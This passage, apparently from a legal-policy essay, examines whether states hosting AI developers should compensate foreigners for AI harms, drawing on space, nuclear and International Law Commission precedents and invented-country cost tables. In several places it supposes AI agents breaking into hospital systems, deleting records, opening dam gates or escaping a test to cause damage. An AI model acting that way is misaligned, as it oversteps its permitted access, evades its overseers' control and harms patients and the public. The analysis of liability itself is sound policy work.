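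The benefit to the launching state does not explain why it must pay. Under the 1967 treaty, states are to explore space for the benefit of all countries, which would be odd if the launching state paid because it alone gained. New Zealand is a launching state when the American company Rocket Lab launches from the Māhia Peninsula, and it owes a victim the same amount however much it earns from the launch site. If there are several launching states, the injured country may demand the whole sum from any one of them. A country that procures a launch does gain from it without flying the rocket, but it also initiated the launch.

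This is the closest any treaty comes to making a state pay simply for hosting a private activity, but no government has tested it on a private launch. The one formal claim under the convention concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval reconnaissance satellite with a nuclear reactor, which broke up over northern Canada in January 1978. Canada and the United States searched a huge area for radioactive debris. Canada spent nearly C$14 million, claimed about C$6 million, and accepted C$3 million in April 1981. The Soviet Union did not admit liability in the settlement. Because the Soviet state had built and run the satellite, the case does not show how a government would respond to a bill for a company's accident.

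### Three layers of money for a nuclear accident

The nuclear treaties are the best place to look for a link between payment and benefit, because some of them divide a bill among countries by formula. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident without proof of fault. The Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963 adds public money. It has thirteen European parties, and the present amounts took effect in January 2022:

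1. The operator, usually through its insurer, pays at least the first €700 million.
2. The state where the plant stands pays what is still missing up to €1.2 billion.
3. All the parties together pay the next €300 million, which brings the total to €1.5 billion.

The operator may be a private company, and its owners' nationality does not matter. The French state owns the electricity company EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, but if one of them had an accident, Britain would have to fill any gap in the middle layer. A state can also require operators to cover that layer themselves. Belgium makes its operators liable for the full €1.2 billion, so the Belgian state would normally owe nothing until the shared layer applied.

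The parties divide the shared €300 million by two measures. They split 35% (€105 million) according to gross domestic product. They split the other 65% (€195 million) according to the thermal power of the reactors on each party's territory, meaning the heat the reactors can produce. The two measures previously had equal weight, so the 2004 revision moved the burden towards countries with many reactors.

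France accounts for about 16% of the parties' combined GDP and about two-thirds of their reactor capacity. It would pay 16% of €105 million (€17 million) plus two-thirds of €195 million (€130 million). The table compares France with three other parties, using rough shares from recent GDP figures and reactor lists.

| Party | Share of GDP | Share of reactor capacity | Contribution to the shared layer |
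|---|---|---|---|
| France | 16% | two-thirds | €147m |
| Spain | 8.5% | 8% | €25m |
| Germany | 23% | almost none | €24m |
| Norway | 2.5% | almost none | €3m |

If an accident in France did €1.5 billion of damage, EDF would owe €700 million. The French government would owe €500 million for the middle layer and €147 million of the shared one, and the other twelve countries would owe the remaining €153 million. That €1.5 billion would cover about one per cent of the cost of the Fukushima disaster, which Japanese government estimates put above ¥20 trillion.

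The United States, Japan, India and Canada belong to a different scheme, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation of 1997, which came into force in 2015. The country where the plant stands must ensure that 300 million special drawing rights (SDRs) are available, usually from the operator. An SDR is an International Monetary Fund unit of account worth roughly $1.40. The members then add an international fund, to which each pays 300 SDRs for every megawatt of its reactors' thermal capacity. Together they pay a further 10% of the total from these payments, split in proportion to their United Nations dues.

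Suppose a member has 30,000 megawatts of reactor capacity and pays 5% of the members' combined UN dues, while all members together have 500,000 megawatts, which is close to the real figure. At 300 SDRs per megawatt, the member's capacity payment is 9 million SDRs, and all members' capacity payments total 150 million. The member also owes 5% of a tenth of that total, or 750,000 SDRs. Altogether it owes 9.75 million SDRs, about $14 million, and more than nine-tenths of this is for its reactor capacity.

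A cap then lowers what the largest members pay. For an accident abroad, no member pays a larger percentage of the total than its percentage of the UN budget plus eight points. The United States pays 22% of the UN budget and has more than half of the members' reactor capacity, so it would pay at most 30%, about half of what the formula would otherwise require. The discount is not based on benefit or danger, and it probably helped persuade the United States to join.

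### Whether the formulas measure benefit or risk

Reactor capacity could stand for either benefit or risk, because a country with more reactors sells more electricity and also has more places where an accident could start. Only cases where a country has just the benefit or just the risk can show which one the formulas follow.

Japan shut down its reactors after Fukushima, and many of them stood idle for over a decade. Under the 1997 convention, an idle reactor still counts toward a state's contribution until its operator has permanently removed the fuel. Italy closed its own reactors after a referendum in 1987 but imports a good deal of French nuclear power. Under the Brussels formula, it pays nothing for those imports, only a share based on its GDP. Both formulas follow the danger, but crudely, because an old reactor with a poor safety record counts the same as a new one of equal size.

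The shares based on GDP and UN dues mostly reflect ability to pay. Norway closed its last research reactors in 2019 and has never had a nuclear power station, yet it would pay about €3 million towards compensation for an accident in France. The payment is easier to understand as a contribution to a mutual insurance scheme. Norwegians whose farms were contaminated by the fallout could claim from the same €1.5 billion. Norway helps to fund it even though other countries created the risk that Norwegian residents bear.

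Under the argument from benefit, Norway would not have to contribute to its own compensation. Neither formula counts the tax or dividends a government collects from nuclear power. The 1997 convention does reserve half of the international fund for damage outside the country where the accident happened. A similar fund for AI might use computing capacity in place of reactor capacity, though that choice concerns how to set the sum.

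### The search for a general rule

Outside these treaties, victims have had little to rely on. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, the Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris Convention nor the similar Vienna Convention. It paid nothing to the other countries where fallout landed, and none of them brought a formal claim. West Germany compensated its own farmers.

The International Law Commission worked on a general rule for lawful but dangerous activities from 1978 to 2006. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) recounts the effort, which Pemmaraju led for its last nine years. His predecessor, Julio Barboza, first proposed that the state itself be strictly liable. After opponents objected that the activities were lawful, Barboza proposed instead that the operator pay even if it was not at fault, and that the state be responsible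 only for a lack of due diligence.

Developing countries had a further objection, prompted by the 1984 gas leak disaster at a plant in Bhopal, India, that the American company Union Carbide controlled. They feared becoming liable to their neighbours for risks that a foreign multinational managed and understood far better than they did.

Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), the main test of which state must prevent harm is where the activity takes place. If an American AI agent ran on servers in Mumbai and broke into a hospital's computers in another country, India could count as the state of origin, although it collects very little tax from foreign AI companies. The United States might share the duty, since the articles allow for several states to have jurisdiction over the same activity. But a rule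 based on territory can leave out the country that gains most.

### Benefit in the Commission's drafts

The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) came closest to recognizing benefit as a factor in compensation, but the Commission never adopted its draft articles. The report proposed that after serious harm the state of origin and the affected state should negotiate compensation, on the principle that the victim should not bear the entire loss. Article 22 listed ten factors for them to consider, including how much the state of origin benefits from the activity and how much the affected state shares in the benefit. According to the commentary, states should not pass the costs of their development to others by exposing them to the risk of activities "for which they alone are the direct beneficiaries".

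Under that draft, Australia would probably have a weaker claim than Nigeria for the same loss, because Australian companies use American AI heavily and Australian pension funds own shares in the industry. Australia's government might have to bear some of the cost. The working group did not intend this to reduce compensation for private victims, so a hospital that suffered the same harm in either country could still expect the same amount.

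Most of the factors in article 22 concern things other than benefit, such as whether the state took precautions, what it knew, and whether victims had already received money. The amount of compensation also starts from the harm, so benefit would mainly help two governments divide a loss. However, the working group gave benefit a larger role in explaining why there should be liability. Without liability, states could leave some of the costs of their activities with people who gain nothing from them and have no say in whether they go ahead. That comes close to the argument about AI, but it combines benefit with control, and the draft did not make states strictly liable. The Commission only annexed the working group's report to its own and asked governments for comments.

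The 2001 articles on prevention also take the state of origin's benefit into account, but they count it in that state's favor. Under article 10, when countries negotiate precautions for a planned dangerous activity, they must weigh, among other factors, its social, economic and technical advantages to the state of origin against the potential harm to the others. The commentary cites a 1927 German case in which Württemberg, Prussia and Baden disputed water sinking away from the Danube. The court sought to compare the advantage to one state with the injury to the other.

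Under article 10, a larger gain is a reason to tolerate more danger. An American negotiator could cite AI's contribution to growth to argue for lighter precautions, whereas under the argument from benefit the same growth is a reason to pay. The two positions are compatible because article 10 concerns what a state may do before an accident, not who pays after one. According to the commentary on article 10, the operator or the state of origin normally bears the cost of precautions, and an exposed country contributes if it wants more protection than the state of origin has to provide.

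### The debate of 2003

By 2003 the International Law Commission had turned to what should happen after an accident that nobody could be blamed for. Its *Summary record of the 2766th meeting* (2003) shows members disagreeing about whether a state could be required to pay because it benefited. Members sit as individual experts, so when they doubted that governments would accept a rule, they were predicting how governments would respond.

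Víctor Rodríguez Cedeño of Venezuela argued that equity required the Commission to allocate none of the loss to victims who do not benefit from the activity. He wanted the operator to pay and the state to be liable only if the operator and its insurer had not compensated the victim fully and promptly. Husain Al-Baharna of Bahrain wanted to share the loss among those who "authorized, managed or benefited from the activity". Djamchid Momtaz of Iran thought that a state could owe the remainder because it was responsible for activities on its territory, and that this fitted the idea of dividing losses among those who benefited.

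Roman Kolodkin of Russia asked what could justify charging a state that had neither caused the pollution nor violated its obligations, an objection any host state would raise. But he said public funding would be acceptable once somebody had explained the basis for it. Momtaz's answer, later in the same meeting, is only partly satisfying. If responsibility for territory is enough to justify the charge, benefit is unnecessary, and if benefit is the real reason, customers and shareholders in other countries benefit too.

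Others doubted that states would agree. Chee Choung Il of South Korea commended the idea of topping up an operator's limited liability but asked whether a state would be willing to contribute. Riad Daoudi of Syria noted that only the space convention, of those the rapporteur had surveyed, referred to state liability. Kolodkin added that states had mostly failed to ratify the liability treaties of the 1990s. At the previous meeting, Robert Rosenstock of the United States had warned that the Commission might be drafting another instrument that only a handful of states would support.

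Martti Koskenniemi of Finland distrusted any balancing of interests. He argued that victims rarely have a voice in the institutions that do the balancing, so such a rule favours powerful industries, and that the Commission should openly side with victims. His objection applies to article 10 and to the 1996 list of factors, since a strong host state negotiating with Nigeria could use both to argue for paying less compensation.

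### Control, and therefore benefit

Under the Commission's 2006 principles, operators should be liable without proof of fault, and states should require insurance. If the money still falls short, the state of origin should ensure that additional resources are available. The commentary explains that the state "is not necessarily obliged to pay such compensation" itself. It could meet the principle by requiring the industry to set up a fund. The principles are non-binding, and the Commission did not try to say which of them were already customary law.

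One passage of the commentary does connect liability to benefit. The Commission wrote that whoever commands, directs or supervises the activity can be liable for that reason, "and hence as the beneficiary". As "hence" shows, the Commission inferred the benefit from the control, so a shareholder or treasury that gains without controlling the activity does not fit the description.

Supervising AI developers probably does not make a government an operator under the principles, though a defender of the argument could claim that it does. The principles define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the incident happens, and the commentary explains control as the power to manage, direct, regulate or oversee. Read literally, this definition would make every regulator an operator. But the commentary's own examples are the holder of a permit and a parent company with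 actual control, not the office that issued the permit. A state can be an operator under the principles, but the natural candidate is the United Arab Emirates, which built Falcon, rather than the United States.

The 2006 commentary also limits what a victim could claim. Damages should not punish, and a victim may recover her loss but should not profit from the harm, which rules out disgorgement (making the responsible party give up its gains). The principles also exclude payment for risk, because they apply only to damage that has occurred. The Trail arbitration, the space convention and the nuclear conventions likewise base compensation on an actual loss or the cost of limiting one. A foreign population that has only been exposed to danger from AI could not bring a claim under any of them.

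### Harm through physical consequences

The 2001 articles and the 2006 principles are also hard to apply to software because they cover only activities that cause harm through their "physical consequences". The Commission chose this wording to exclude trade, monetary and similar policies, which often hurt people abroad. But the 2001 commentary also requires the activity to have a physical quality that causes the harm.

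Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's records and a patient dies because doctors cannot see her allergies. The death is physical, and so are the servers and cables. The host state would answer that the harm came from the information in the signals, whereas smelter fumes injure crops because of what they are made of. That answer is plausible, but it would have surprising results. If an agent sent a command that opened a dam's gates, the flood would clearly be physical, yet it would still be open to argument whether the flood resulted from the physical quality of running an AI model. A court that wanted to cover such cases probably could, since the Commission refused to list the covered activities partly because new technology would soon make any list out of date.

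In the commentary's example, stockpiling weapons counts as dangerous because the explosives might blow up by accident, not merely because someone may later use them in a war. By analogy, a host state would have a good defence against a compensation claim if a criminal used a model developed there to attack a hospital, and a weaker one if an AI agent escaped from a test and did the damage itself.

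Even where the principles apply, they have not produced an enforceable duty. The General Assembly took note of them in 2006, but governments have not turned them into a treaty. States have agreed to pay for harm abroad in a few fields where they could see the danger clearly. In the nuclear treaties they also limited the amount. The space convention has no such limit, but governments negotiated it mostly with their own rockets in mind. Launches were rare, and a falling satellite was as likely to land on one country as on another of the same size. Most of these conditions are absent for AI, since the leading developers are private and most countries have none. Governments that wanted a similar duty for AI would not have to settle what "physical consequences" means, because the Commission's commentary leaves them free to name the activity in a treaty of their own.

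## How much would be owed, to whom and in what form

Governments writing such a treaty would have to agree on an amount, which depends on foreigners' losses if the host state owes compensation for those losses, or on the state's gain if it owes because it benefited. Let H be the harm that a host state's AI industry does abroad or, before any harm has occurred, the harm expected on average. Let B be the host state's net gain from the industry after subsidies, supervision and other public costs.

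If foreigners lose H and the host state gains B, full compensation requires the state to pay H and disgorgement requires it to pay B, regardless of which is larger. Butt holds that the state owes compensation only up to the amount it gained, so it would pay the smaller of H and B.

### Three years in an imaginary country

The numbers in this example are invented. A country called Dray hosts several frontier developers and gains $40 billion a year from them. In an ordinary year, their systems do $2 billion of damage abroad that neither the developers nor their insurers pay for. In a bad year, an attack shuts down hospitals and payment systems in several countries, and the unpaid damage is $100 billion. Each year there is also a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost other countries $5 trillion. Multiplying that chance by the cost gives a yearly risk payment of $5 billion.

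| Year | Harm abroad (H) | Full compensation | Capped at the gain | Disgorgement (B) | Payment for risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $2bn | $2bn | $2bn | $40bn | $5bn |
| Bad | $100bn | $100bn | $40bn | $40bn | $5bn |
| Catastrophic | $5,000bn | $5,000bn | $40bn | $40bn | $5bn |

In an ordinary year, disgorgement would collect $40 billion, twenty times the $2 billion that victims lost, and someone would have to decide who gets the remaining $38 billion. In a bad year, victims would be left $60 billion short because the amount collected is capped.

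The cap would leave foreigners bearing more than 99% of the expected loss from a catastrophe, the danger that worries people most. If the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, Dray's promise to pay $40 billion afterward is worth an average of $40 million a year, while the expected loss is $5 billion a year. Full compensation would cover the whole loss, but it would require $5 trillion, about what the US federal government collects in a year, and a promise to pay that much to foreigners would be unreliable.

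The payment for risk depends on a probability that nobody knows. Dray owes $500 million a year if the true chance is 0.01%, and $50 billion a year, more than it gains, if the chance is 1%. Even a payment equal to the true average loss is probably too low, because people will usually pay more than that to avoid ruin.

Yearly payments are also a poor substitute for compensation. If the catastrophe came in the tenth year, Dray would have paid $50 billion, or 1% of the loss, and the recipients might already have spent it on schools. But if Dray made the yearly payments and then compensated the victims in full, it would pay twice for the same danger. A treaty could avoid this by treating the yearly payments as an advance on any later compensation.

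H is also hard to measure, especially when people die. In 1995 a chapter of a United Nations climate report valued deaths in poor countries at a small fraction of deaths in rich ones, because its method relied on what people could afford to pay for safety. Developing countries protested. By that method, H would be much lower for an attack on the hospital in Lagos than for the same attack in Zurich. Using one figure for everyone seems fairer, but the total depends heavily on the figure chosen. At the roughly $13 million per death that American regulators use, about 400,000 deaths would come to $5 trillion.

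### Which gain counts

Dray's $40 billion is the total benefit it gets from the industry. A narrower version of B counts only what Dray gains because its developers don't pay for the risk. Suppose that testing agents on isolated networks would cost the developers $1 billion a year and cut the expected foreign loss from $5 billion to $1 billion. Careful developers would pay for isolation and insure against the remaining loss, which would cost another $1 billion, ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit. Dray's developers do neither, so they save $2 billion a year.

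Butt's comparison with a just world isolates the narrower gain, which is easier to justify as a basis for compensation. The patient in Lagos has no obvious claim on money that developers earned through good engineering, but she can object to their saving money by leaving her exposed.

The narrower gain is harder to measure than the industry's total contribution, which economists can estimate at least roughly, as Furman did for GDP. Estimating the narrower gain means working out what the industry would have looked like under rules it never had. Developers could probably say what isolated testing costs, but no insurer sells cover for a $5 trillion loss, so there is no premium to base an estimate on. Some of what developers save without such rules also leaves the country, through lower prices for foreign customers or higher profits for foreign shareholders.

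The narrower gain, from leaving the risk unpaid, can also be larger than the saving on a single budget suggests. Suppose skipping safeguards lets Dray's developers release a model six months early, which gives Dray's government a lead over its rivals. All of that lead comes from the unpaid risk, and nobody knows how to price the lead. On the other hand, some projects would not exist if developers had to pay for their risks. If a project earns $300 million and would need $500 million of insurance, a developer that had to insure it would drop it, so the narrower gain is $300 million, not the $500 million saved on insurance.

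There is a practical reason not to base the sum on either version of B. If Dray has to pay exactly the $2 billion that carelessness saved, it does equally well whether or not it is careful, and if a tribunal underestimates the saving even slightly, Dray profits from being careless. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made this argument about liability in general in 1994. If Dray instead has to pay the expected harm, carelessness costs it $5 billion a year and care costs its industry and treasury $2 billion, so it has a strong reason to require isolated tests. A government could therefore accept that Dray owes because it benefits and still base the payment on H.

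### What people abroad gain

Dray's government may answer that its AI industry does foreigners more good than harm, and that a fair calculation would subtract the benefits from the harms. The benefits may well be large. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a billion people use ChatGPT. The United States has about 340 million people, so at least 650 million of these users must live elsewhere.

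The value of the service to foreign users is less clear. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American adults had gained $97 billion from generative AI in the previous year, beyond what they paid for it. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month, and the average answer was $98. Such answers are not very reliable, and comparable figures for other countries are scarce. But if 650 million foreign users valued ChatGPT at only $1 a month more than it cost them, they would gain $7.8 billion a year, which is more than Dray's payment for risk.

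These gains are spread unevenly. Microsoft's researchers estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the richer "global North" used generative AI in late 2025, compared with 14% in the global South. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives some reasons. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Prices have fallen since, and OpenAI has introduced a cheaper plan, starting in India. Dennis and colleagues also point out that most people can already use free or downloadable models that are close to the best ones.

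Adding up a country's gains and risks hides the people who bear only the risks. A bus company may save a town's commuters millions, but if one of its buses hits a man who always walks, a court would not subtract the commuters' savings from his damages. Nor would it subtract his own savings if he had taken the bus the week before, because he paid for that ride. Likewise, any compensation owed to the patient in Lagos should not be reduced because her neighbour uses ChatGPT.

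The objection is stronger against payment for risk. Someone in Lagos who uses ChatGPT for an hour a day and faces a tiny danger from AI is probably better off on balance, and she might not think that anyone owes her money. But she could have had the same service from a developer that tested its agents safely, so her gains should be measured in the same way as Dray's. If foreigners may claim only what Dray gained by not paying for the risk, Dray may subtract only what foreigners gained because the risk was not paid for, perhaps a slightly cheaper subscription. If Dray wants to count everything its industry does for the world, foreigners can reasonably ask it to count the full $40 billion as its own gain.

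Governments sometimes trade away their citizens' claims for a larger benefit. In 1981, as part of the deal that freed the Americans held hostage in Tehran, the United States agreed to bar them from suing Iran. Nigeria's government could likewise give up its citizens' claims against Dray in exchange for cheap AI services. That would settle what Dray owed in law, though the patient might still feel that her government had sold something that belonged to her.

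### Who would receive the money

Compensation for harm is owed to whoever suffered the loss, but it is harder to say who should be paid for bearing risk, because billions of people bear some of it. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether every state should get an equal share of AI's proceeds, whether shares should follow population, and whether the least developed states should get more. Dividing Dray's $5 billion by each of these rules would give many states very different amounts.

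Equal shares for the 193 members of the United Nations would be about $26 million each, or about $2,600 per person in Tuvalu and less than two cents per person in India. Dividing the money in proportion to population would give everyone outside Dray about 60 cents, which would cost more to deliver than it is worth to most of them. Dividing it in proportion to expected loss in dollars would send most of it to rich countries, because they have the most computers to attack and the highest incomes to lose, so Australia would get much more than Nigeria.

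Giving more to poor countries is attractive, but a defender needs a reason connected to why compensation is owed. One such reason is that poor hospitals are less able to protect themselves or recover, so the same attack does more harm to the people who depend on them. If the reason is only that Nigerians need the money more, Dray's payment is aid, and Dray would owe as much to equally needy people whom AI had never endangered.

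Paying governments is simpler than paying individuals, but a government may keep the money. Dennis and colleagues mention this worry, and also that people will object if outsiders decide who gets what inside their country. Dray could avoid some of these problems by spending the $5 billion on things that protect everyone, such as security staff for hospitals abroad.

### Dividing the debt among host states

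Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two other countries, Elva and Fenn, host the remaining frontier developers, and that all three hosts agree to share a yearly payment of $5 billion. Dray collects 60% of their combined gain and creates 40% of the risk. Elva collects 30% of the gain but creates only 20% of the risk, because it requires isolated tests. Fenn's developer gives its models away, so Fenn collects only 10% of the gain but creates 40% of the risk. The last column of the table uses the weights from the Brussels nuclear convention, with gain in place of GDP and risk in place of reactor capacity.

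| Host | Divided by gain | Divided by risk | 35% by gain, 65% by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dray | $3.0bn | $2.0bn | $2.35bn |
| Elva | $1.5bn | $1.0bn | $1.18bn |
| Fenn | $0.5bn | $2.0bn | $1.48bn |

If states pay in proportion to their gains, Dray pays for part of the danger Fenn creates and Elva gets no credit for its safety rule. Dividing the cost by risk rewards Elva for the rule but ignores benefit. It also requires Fenn to pay a lot, though Fenn has earned little from models that people elsewhere use for free. The mixture is a reasonable compromise, but the argument from benefit gives no reason to set the weights at 35 and 65.

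Negotiators would also need a way to measure risk. If they used computing capacity, the United States would pay almost three-quarters of the risk-based portion, according to the Carnegie researchers' figures for 2025. But computing capacity is a worse guide to the danger from AI than reactor capacity is to nuclear danger. A careless test uses the same chips as an isolated one, and much of the world's AI hardware is used to answer routine questions. Fenn's free models may run mostly on chips in other countries, including those at risk.

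Host states could adjust the shares for each country's accident record, just as insurers raise premiums for employers with many injuries. But this would give governments and developers a reason to hide incidents, and OpenAI already took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. A discount for letting foreign inspectors see internal tests would probably work better.

### A share of tax, an insurance layer or access

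Giving foreigners a share of tax revenue fits disgorgement best. Dennis and colleagues say the simplest way for a state to do this is to tax AI profits and increase foreign aid. They also warn against counting on it, because in 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN aid target of 0.7% of national income. The amount shared would also depend on developers' profits rather than the danger they create, so foreigners would receive very little from a company that ran reckless tests while losing money.

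Legislatures would find it harder to divert money from a separate fund, but governments still have to contribute, and they have pledged little to the fund for poor countries that suffer losses from climate change. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they stated that its article on loss and damage gave no basis for liability or compensation. They later set up the fund, and by 2025 had pledged less than $800 million to it, including $17.5 million from the United States. An AI fund on the same terms would let host states pay without admitting a debt, which would make agreement easier but contributions smaller.

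State-backed insurance is residual liability with a ceiling, and it fits compensation for harm. Tran notes that insurers are already testing policies for financial losses from chatbot errors, where the victim and the loss are fairly easy to identify. For larger accidents, she describes the state as a possible insurer of last resort. In Dray's bad year, developers and their insurers might pay the first $10 billion and the state the next $50 billion, leaving $40 billion uncovered. If each year had a 2% chance of being that bad, the state would pay an average of $1 billion a year, and it could charge its developers that amount.

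This seems the best option for most losses, because the money goes to people who need it and nobody has to send 60 cents to each person on earth. It also helps people who only bear a risk, since a hospital is safer if it can count on being paid. But the hospital has to be able to claim, and Tran warns that relying on private insurance in countries with weak insurance markets could make access to compensation more unequal. A Swiss bank has lawyers to pursue Dray's insurer, but a clinic in rural Nigeria would need a claims office with simple forms and a low standard of proof. No form of insurance would be enough for the $5 trillion catastrophe, and money could not help the people it killed. Dray can only really meet that part of the debt by making the catastrophe less likely.

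A host state might prefer to offer access to its AI systems as compensation, since this costs it little and wins customers. But access could add to the danger it is meant to compensate for. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to powerful systems can increase misuse, and that a state which depends on foreign AI can be threatened with losing it. They also point out that money is more flexible, because recipients can spend it on AI or on something else. Access makes more sense when the system itself protects people. They suggest sharing tools for cyber defence, and mention that the United States gives satellite-tracking data even to China to prevent collisions. A tool that finds weaknesses in a hospital's network would reduce H as well as compensate for it.

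### Plans that already exist

The best-developed plans for sharing AI's proceeds would pay the host state's own residents. Altman wants six large companies to give the US government 5% stakes, worth about $800 billion by Hill and Menke's estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. Hill and Menke think this is far too little, but they want a fund to meet American needs, such as Social Security and the national debt. According to The Next Web (2026), the public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed in April would pay its returns directly to American citizens.

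Sanders's bill goes furthest. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, a 5% yearly dividend could pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. Sanders says that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". The tax lawyer Andrew Leahey likewise compares human knowledge to oil, and points to the fund that pays Alaskans a yearly dividend from oil money. But unlike Alaska's oil, the work AI learned from comes from people all over the world. Split among everyone in the world, a 5% payout on $7 trillion, or $350 billion, would come to about $42 each, which is at least 3.7% of average yearly income in a low-income country.

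This claim rests on what people contributed to AI, not on the risk they bear. A Nigerian novelist whose books went into a training set could make it, but the patient in Lagos may never have written anything a model learned from. Still, the fund is large enough to pay for risk. Taking Dray's $5 billion out of the $350 billion would cut each American's dividend by about $15.

Anthropic's planned public benefit fund is not limited to Americans. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the fund could give money to charities or directly to "specific populations", and that it would receive more shares as the company grew. Shareholders had yet to approve it when Anthropic announced it in October. Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* adds that Anthropic was valued at close to $1 trillion earlier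 in the year, so a 5% stake would be worth nearly $50 billion. The company had not said who would benefit, but gave the effects of AI on workers as an example of what the fund might address. A gift from a developer does not pay its host state's debt, although it could reduce what victims still need.

The GovAI report does consider people abroad, but compensation for risk is not among its reasons for sharing. Dennis and colleagues identify three motives: economic growth in poorer countries, those countries' ability to develop and control technology for themselves, and the diplomatic interests of leading states. They discuss cross-border harm, but as a reason for states to cooperate on safety and as a danger of spreading powerful systems too widely.

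The difference between a gift and compensation matters when a state attaches conditions. Dennis and colleagues suggest that host states could offer AI's benefits to countries that join safety agreements, and the United States might also use them to win support for its export controls. Those are fair conditions for a gift. But if Dray owes Nigeria $100 million for exposing Nigerians to danger, it cannot require Nigeria to sign an agreement first, just as a driver who injures a cyclist cannot demand a favor before paying her hospital bill. The GovAI report also considers whether markets will spread AI's benefits anyway, making sharing redundant. That would be a good reason to give less aid but not less compensation, because markets do not pay bystanders for risks.

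### Whether paying could make things worse

A host state that pays compensation for the danger it causes may come to think it has bought the right to cause it. In an experiment around 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six day-care centres in Haifa introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, apparently because parents had treated it as a price. Governments and AI companies would find a $5 billion bill harder to ignore than parents found a $3 fine, but there is a real risk of the same effect if compensation replaces safety rules.

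Compensation does not have to replace safety rules. In the Trail Smelter case, the arbitrators limited the smelter's emissions and also said that Canada should pay for any damage that occurred within those limits. A treaty on AI could likewise state that payment does not excuse carelessness, and could set higher payments for host states that do not require developers to test their systems in isolated environments.

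A related problem is that poor people may accept too little. In 1988 Nigerians discovered that an Italian businessman had been paying a man in the port town of Koko about $100 a month to keep thousands of drums of toxic waste in his yard. African governments responded in 1991 by agreeing a treaty that banned imports of hazardous waste, rather than by asking for a higher rent. Some risks from AI may also call for a ban, and a government that accepts payment on its citizens' behalf should still be able to ask for one later.

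Critics also say that a levy to fund compensation would slow useful growth. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, a column from ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that a tax on computing power would make AI more expensive and discourage its use, especially by smaller firms. Its examples include drug development, weather forecasting and fraud detection. The column is about a domestic tax meant to replace lost revenue from wages, not about compensation, but its point is a good objection to any general levy on computing power, because such a levy would also tax uses like weather forecasting that do not endanger people abroad.

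The objection is weaker against a levy that matches the risk. Suppose a developer's test is worth $20 million to it and imposes an expected loss of $30 million on foreigners. A $30 million charge would stop the test, but the world would lose nothing overall. If the test were worth $50 million, the developer would pay the charge and go ahead. Nobody knows the risk well, though, so the charge could easily be set too high and stop useful work. Dray could reduce that danger by starting with a low charge, or by paying compensation from general taxation, although taxation would put part of the cost on people who gain nothing from AI.

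ITIF also argues that a compute tax would drive investment abroad without slowing AI down. It says companies are already considering Brazil and Mexico for data centres because of opposition in the United States, but it does not estimate how many would move because of a tax. Data centres are easier to move than a San Francisco developer's engineers and investors, so a charge on a developer's home state would probably drive less investment abroad than one on computing power. Still, a small country could try to attract developers by promising never to pay for their accidents, much as Panama and Liberia attract ships with light regulation and low taxes.

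Oil shipping has a solution to this problem. After a large spill, international funds pay what the shipowner and its insurer do not cover. The money comes from companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea in the member countries, regardless of where the ship is registered, so a shipowner cannot escape the system by changing flags. An AI fund could work similarly, with a charge on large companies that buy AI services in any member country, wherever the developer is based. The people who gain from the risk would then pay for it, as the argument from benefit requires. But many of those companies would be in Australia, Britain and Nigeria, and the host state would pay nothing except as a customer.
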